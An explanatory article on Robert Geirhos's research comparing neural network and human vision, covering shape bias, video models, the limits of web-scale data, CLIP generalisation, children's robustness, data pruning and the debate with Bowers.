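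The image-processing part of these models seems to retain both cues, while the language part selects one. The models whose confidence the team could measure put almost all of it on a single answer, and the second most likely answer was usually not the one that matched the conflicting cue. A shape bias score therefore depends partly on the question the model is given, and a model with a low score may still encode the shape.

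### Video models

In 2025 Geirhos returned to the benefits of scale. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that video generators will become general-purpose vision models, much as large language models became general-purpose tools for text. They credit large generative models and web-scale training data in both cases. Geirhos had the idea for the project and was one of its three leads.

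The team gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video solved the task. Across 18,384 videos, Veo 3 could outline objects, remove noise and solve simple mazes without specific training for most of these tasks. It solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. It could also pick out the cat in a cue-conflict image.

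Veo 3 still did worse than specialised models on many tasks, and scored below chance on visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object. An outside evaluation, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), likewise found that Veo 3 could handle simple spatial layouts but was unreliable on complex ones, and often produced misaligned or self-intersecting shapes in geometry tasks. Veo 3 improved rapidly on Veo 2, but comparing them does not separate the effect of data from those of model size and training method. The study also did not measure whether Veo 3 fails on the same images as people.

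Wiedemer and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound, because a different picture of the same problem might produce a better answer. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which a ball rolls down ramps into one of three buckets. The original puzzles are plain line drawings. The team used an image editor to turn the lines into wooden shelves and the ball into a billiard ball, and checked that the edits had not made the puzzles easier.

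Veo 3.1's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 59.3%. A majority vote over 20 attempts at the original drawings raised it only to 50.0%. The team also made versions with depth but unnatural textures, and most models did not do significantly better on these than on the drawings. The improvement therefore came from realism rather than depth.

Veo 3.1 solves the same problem far more often when it is presented in a realistic picture than in a drawing, probably because most of the model's training videos look like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that tests based on sketches can seriously underestimate what video models can do. The result also suggests that the robustness gap has not disappeared in these models.

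## Why he says more of the same data is not enough

In their 2023 review of neural networks as models of human vision, Felix Wichmann and Geirhos listed "more (of the same) data is all we need" among several beliefs they considered myths. They accepted that larger datasets had made networks far more robust, but doubted that making a dataset taken from the internet large enough would correct its faults.

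### Biases in large datasets

Vision scientists control every image in an experiment, but nobody can check each of the 3.6 billion images used to train SWAG, a 2022 model. Developers hope that such a collection is varied enough to avoid systematic biases and include a sensible mix of easy and hard images. Wichmann and Geirhos thought neither hope was justified.

For example, people often photograph animals the way they take portraits, with a sharp subject against a blurred background. A network can then use the blur as a shortcut for detecting animals, and adding more photographs of the same kind will not remove that shortcut.

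In earlier work with Kristof Meding and Luca Schulze Buschoff, the two authors found that far too many ImageNet pictures are either trivially easy or impossible to classify. A network probably learns little from either kind.

The review also describes how Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried to recreate the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. The accuracy of existing networks dropped by 10–12% on the new photographs, although people would see nothing unusual about them. Small details of how the images were selected evidently mattered. The result applies directly to ImageNet classifiers but is weaker evidence about models trained on web-scale collections.

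### Failures that people do not share

Even the best networks in the 2021 study had only about half the error consistency with people that people had with one another, and none came close to human accuracy on blurred images.

Unusual viewpoints caused larger failures. In one experiment that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, eight networks typically recognised 70–80% of standard ImageNet pictures. On objects seen from slightly unusual angles, most scored below 20% and the best scored below 50%, although people can easily recognise the published examples. The researchers had searched for the angles that caused the most errors, so these figures overstate how often a network would fail at a randomly chosen angle.

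People and machines differ even more clearly in how they respond to adversarial images. Wichmann and Geirhos made a ResNet-50 classify a photograph of a banana as a crocodile, a power drill or a baseball, as they chose, by changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. They conjecture that no change that small could make a person see a crocodile. Nobody has proved this, because the usual methods of finding such changes require knowing exactly how each pixel affects the output, which isn't known for people. Somewhat larger changes can influence people who see an image for only 63–71 milliseconds, but the experiment that found this used similar categories, such as spiders and snakes.

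Wichmann and Geirhos combined these failures in a thought experiment. Someone could assemble a dataset of adversarial images and slightly unusual viewpoints that people would recognise about as well as usual, but on which a network's accuracy could fall to 0%. Someone could also collect distorted images that people consistently get wrong and networks get right. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that this would be impossible if people and networks recognised images in similar ways.

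The images that people get wrong are the more persuasive part of this argument, because nobody has to design them to fool a particular observer. But almost any two observers will disagree on some images by chance, so the difference would support the argument only if it reappeared when new people saw the same images.

Wichmann and Geirhos called their verdict "a snapshot in time" and expected networks to improve. They also listed as a myth the belief that some tasks will always be beyond neural networks. In theory, a network can represent any rule that links images to answers, so the failure of a few networks cannot prove that a task is impossible. They recommended more research on inductive biases, because people are born with a highly structured brain that helps them learn from comparatively few examples.

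### Whether CLIP's test images were really unfamiliar

Geirhos's 2018 experiments showed that a network trained on one distortion could still fail on another. Researchers therefore need to know what a model was trained on to judge whether it can handle new conditions. Sketches were out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but a collection of web images contains many sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this problem in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. The collection contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard sketch test, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in its training data, and 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

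The team then removed the close matches. They started with about 201 million images from LAION, with its duplicates removed, and ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every image in the combined collection that was more similar to the sketch than that picture was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

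A CLIP model trained on the remaining images recognised 44.8% of the sketches, down from 50.2%. A network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to recognise about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But the deletions had left many other sketches in the training set. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals could remain, and CLIP could learn from them what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in a training set from the 2023 study were renditions, even after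 the team had removed close matches to six test sets.

They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on natural images and renditions, after removing misplaced pictures from the test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
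| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition tests, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to unfamiliar kinds of image.

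The 2024 experiment is the better test of whether CLIP can handle an unfamiliar style, because it removed nearly all examples of that style. "Illusion" is still a little strong, because the model trained on natural images did much better than guessing, and models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The team also had to extrapolate from 57 million images to the billions used for the largest models.

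Given these results, CLIP's human-like errors on sketches in the 2021 study may be due in large part to the sketches in its training data. This explanation is less likely for its errors on eidolons and cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and his colleagues thought were rare online.

### How much children need to see

If people became robust only by seeing an enormous number of images, young children should handle distorted images much worse than adults do. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, a study led by Lukas Huber. They tested nine adults and 146 children aged 4 to 15 from 17 schools in Bern.

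The procedure was the same as in the earlier experiments with adults, except that each image stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds and the children pointed to their answer on a laminated sheet. The team made the task a game in which the children helped a character, such as a spy or a detective, train for the job. Some children saw images with salt-and-pepper noise, others saw eidolons, and the rest saw cue-conflict images. Together, the children and adults gave 23,474 answers.

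Even the 4–6-year-olds recognised distorted images better than networks trained on ImageNet. The children were less accurate than adults overall, but distortion reduced both groups' accuracy by a similar proportion. Much of the gap between children and adults came from particular categories. For example, the children recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%.

The children also seemed to use much the same strategy as adults. The youngest group already had a shape bias of 88%. On noisy images, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups, compared with 0.127 between people and networks.

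To compare experience, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a person has seen:

images seen = seconds awake × eye fixations per second

The fixation rate ranged from 2.56 per second for the youngest children to 3.42 for adults. By this count, the 13–15-year-olds had seen about 779 million images. SWAG was about as accurate as they were on distorted images, but it had processed 7.2 billion, because it trained on 3.6 billion images twice. The estimate for people is generous, since successive glances often show almost the same scene. The team therefore also calculated totals assuming a new image every second, every eight seconds and every minute.

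One network, BiT-M, did not fit the pattern when the team counted only different images. It was trained on 14 million of them, about as many as a 6- or 7-year-old has seen by one of the lower estimates, and it was about as robust as a child that age. But its training repeated those images many times, and when the team counted every repetition, BiT-M also needed far more images than the children.

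The comparison favours people in some ways. To avoid frustrating the children, the team used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. The children also had unlimited time to answer. Neither choice would easily explain why distortion affected young children and adults so similarly.

The study is good evidence that people do not need billions of images to become robust, but it cannot show why. Children see a continuous stream of views, move around objects and touch them, so their data may be better. Evolution has also given them useful inductive biases, but the experiment could not separate these from early experience because it could not test children younger than four. Huber and colleagues add that imagination and dreams might create extra training examples from what a child has already seen.

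Adults can also improve with little practice. Jang and Tong (2025) found in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* that people were already quite robust to noise before training. They improved further after a few hundred noisy examples, but only for the categories they had practised.

### Choosing images instead of adding them

A year before the review, Geirhos had worked on making training sets smaller. He and Ben Sorscher were equal first authors of a paper on data pruning, which means discarding the training examples that contribute least. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, started from the observation that a network's error often follows a power law:

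error ≈ c × P^(−ν)

P is the number of training examples, and c and ν are constants. Because ν is usually small, reducing the error takes much more data. Going from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much, and on the same curve another tenfold increase would reduce the error only to about 1.3%. More data helps so little because most randomly chosen new examples repeat what the network has already learned.

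The team first studied a perceptron, a simple network that separates two categories with a flat boundary. Examples close to the boundary are hard, and those far from it are easy. Keeping the easy examples worked better when data was scarce, because the network still had to learn the basics. When data was plentiful, the hard examples were more useful because they showed exactly where the boundary lay.

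With randomly chosen examples, the perceptron's error fell in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If the team discarded a larger share of the examples as the collection grew, the error could fall exponentially with the number they kept, but only if they ranked the examples accurately by difficulty. When the boundary used for the ranking was 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%.

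In practice, a small ResNet trained on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 also learned better from easy examples when data was scarce and from hard ones when it was plentiful. On ImageNet, the team grouped similar pictures without using their labels and treated the most typical picture in each group as the easiest. They could discard 20% of the dataset this way without losing accuracy. But most existing methods for ranking examples worked poorly on ImageNet, and all of them made the categories less balanced.

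Sorscher and colleagues expected larger savings on web-scale collections and proposed carefully selected "foundation datasets" that developers could reuse for many models. Their results support Geirhos's view that the choice of images matters as well as how many there are. But the main experiments measured accuracy on standard test images, so they do not show that a pruned dataset would make a network's errors more human-like.

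The 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues also supports this view. Training on 100 million LAION images they selected gave roughly the same results as training on a set twice as large. But they chose images that resembled six test sets, so models trained on the smaller set might do worse on other tasks.

### The dispute with Bowers

Some psychologists think the problem goes beyond the training data. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that networks explain almost no findings from psychology, although many researchers call them the best models of human vision. They object to judging a model by how well it predicts brain activity or behaviour across a large set of images. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, but the two work in completely different ways.

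The examples Bowers and colleagues give include data from Geirhos's own team, which altered images to test which features networks use. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain and to behaviour, averages the results over all those alterations, so readers can no longer tell from the score what any one of them revealed. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models with controlled experiments that change one feature at a time.

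This criticism weakens the case for treating a high benchmark score as proof of human-like vision. It affects Geirhos's use of error consistency less, because he relies mainly on low scores to show that people and networks differ, and because he had already warned that different processes can produce the same answers.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, replied that some claims about deep neural networks (DNNs) were exaggerated. They agreed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial images and rely too much on local features, but saw no evidence that future networks could never overcome such problems. They noted that networks had once failed on distorted images and relied on texture, but that some now matched people on many distortions and had a shape bias similar to people's.

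They also thought it unfair to single out networks for failing psychological tests that no other working model could pass. Most networks had learned only to label still photographs, so their failure on very different tasks was unsurprising. They thought a model of vision should predict and explain human behaviour, and should be able to process actual images so that researchers can test its predictions.

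Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, answered that they had never proposed abandoning networks, and that improving them with new designs, tasks and training data was one of four approaches they had recommended. They rejected the idea that a useful model must recognise photographs. An older model, JIM, works only with simple line drawings, but it accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together, and current networks do not. They called the belief that networks are the most promising way forward a "faith-based prophecy".

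The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest, including that training needs to be closer to human experience. They disagree mainly about how much to bet on neural networks. Past progress gives Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos some reason for optimism, but accuracy and shape bias have improved much more than error consistency. The possibility that a future network will succeed is also not evidence that current networks see as people do.

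### Whether larger models become more human-like

Another commentary in the same exchange, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), reports that the mismatch between human and network strategies is growing as networks become larger and more accurate.

Later research is more mixed, partly because "alignment" can mean several things. The 2025 paper *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews earlier findings. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have better Brain-Scores, but the improvement levelled off among the most accurate models. Other researchers compared which images people and models treat as similar, and found that neither larger models nor different architectures significantly improved the match. In another study, more complex models matched human brain activity less well.

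On simpler visual tasks, a model may not need to be especially large. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that models of various sizes, designs and training methods could all match human behaviour well. Convolutional networks always matched it best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images and text did so in their middle layers. Comparing only the final layers would therefore make those transformers look less human-like than they are.
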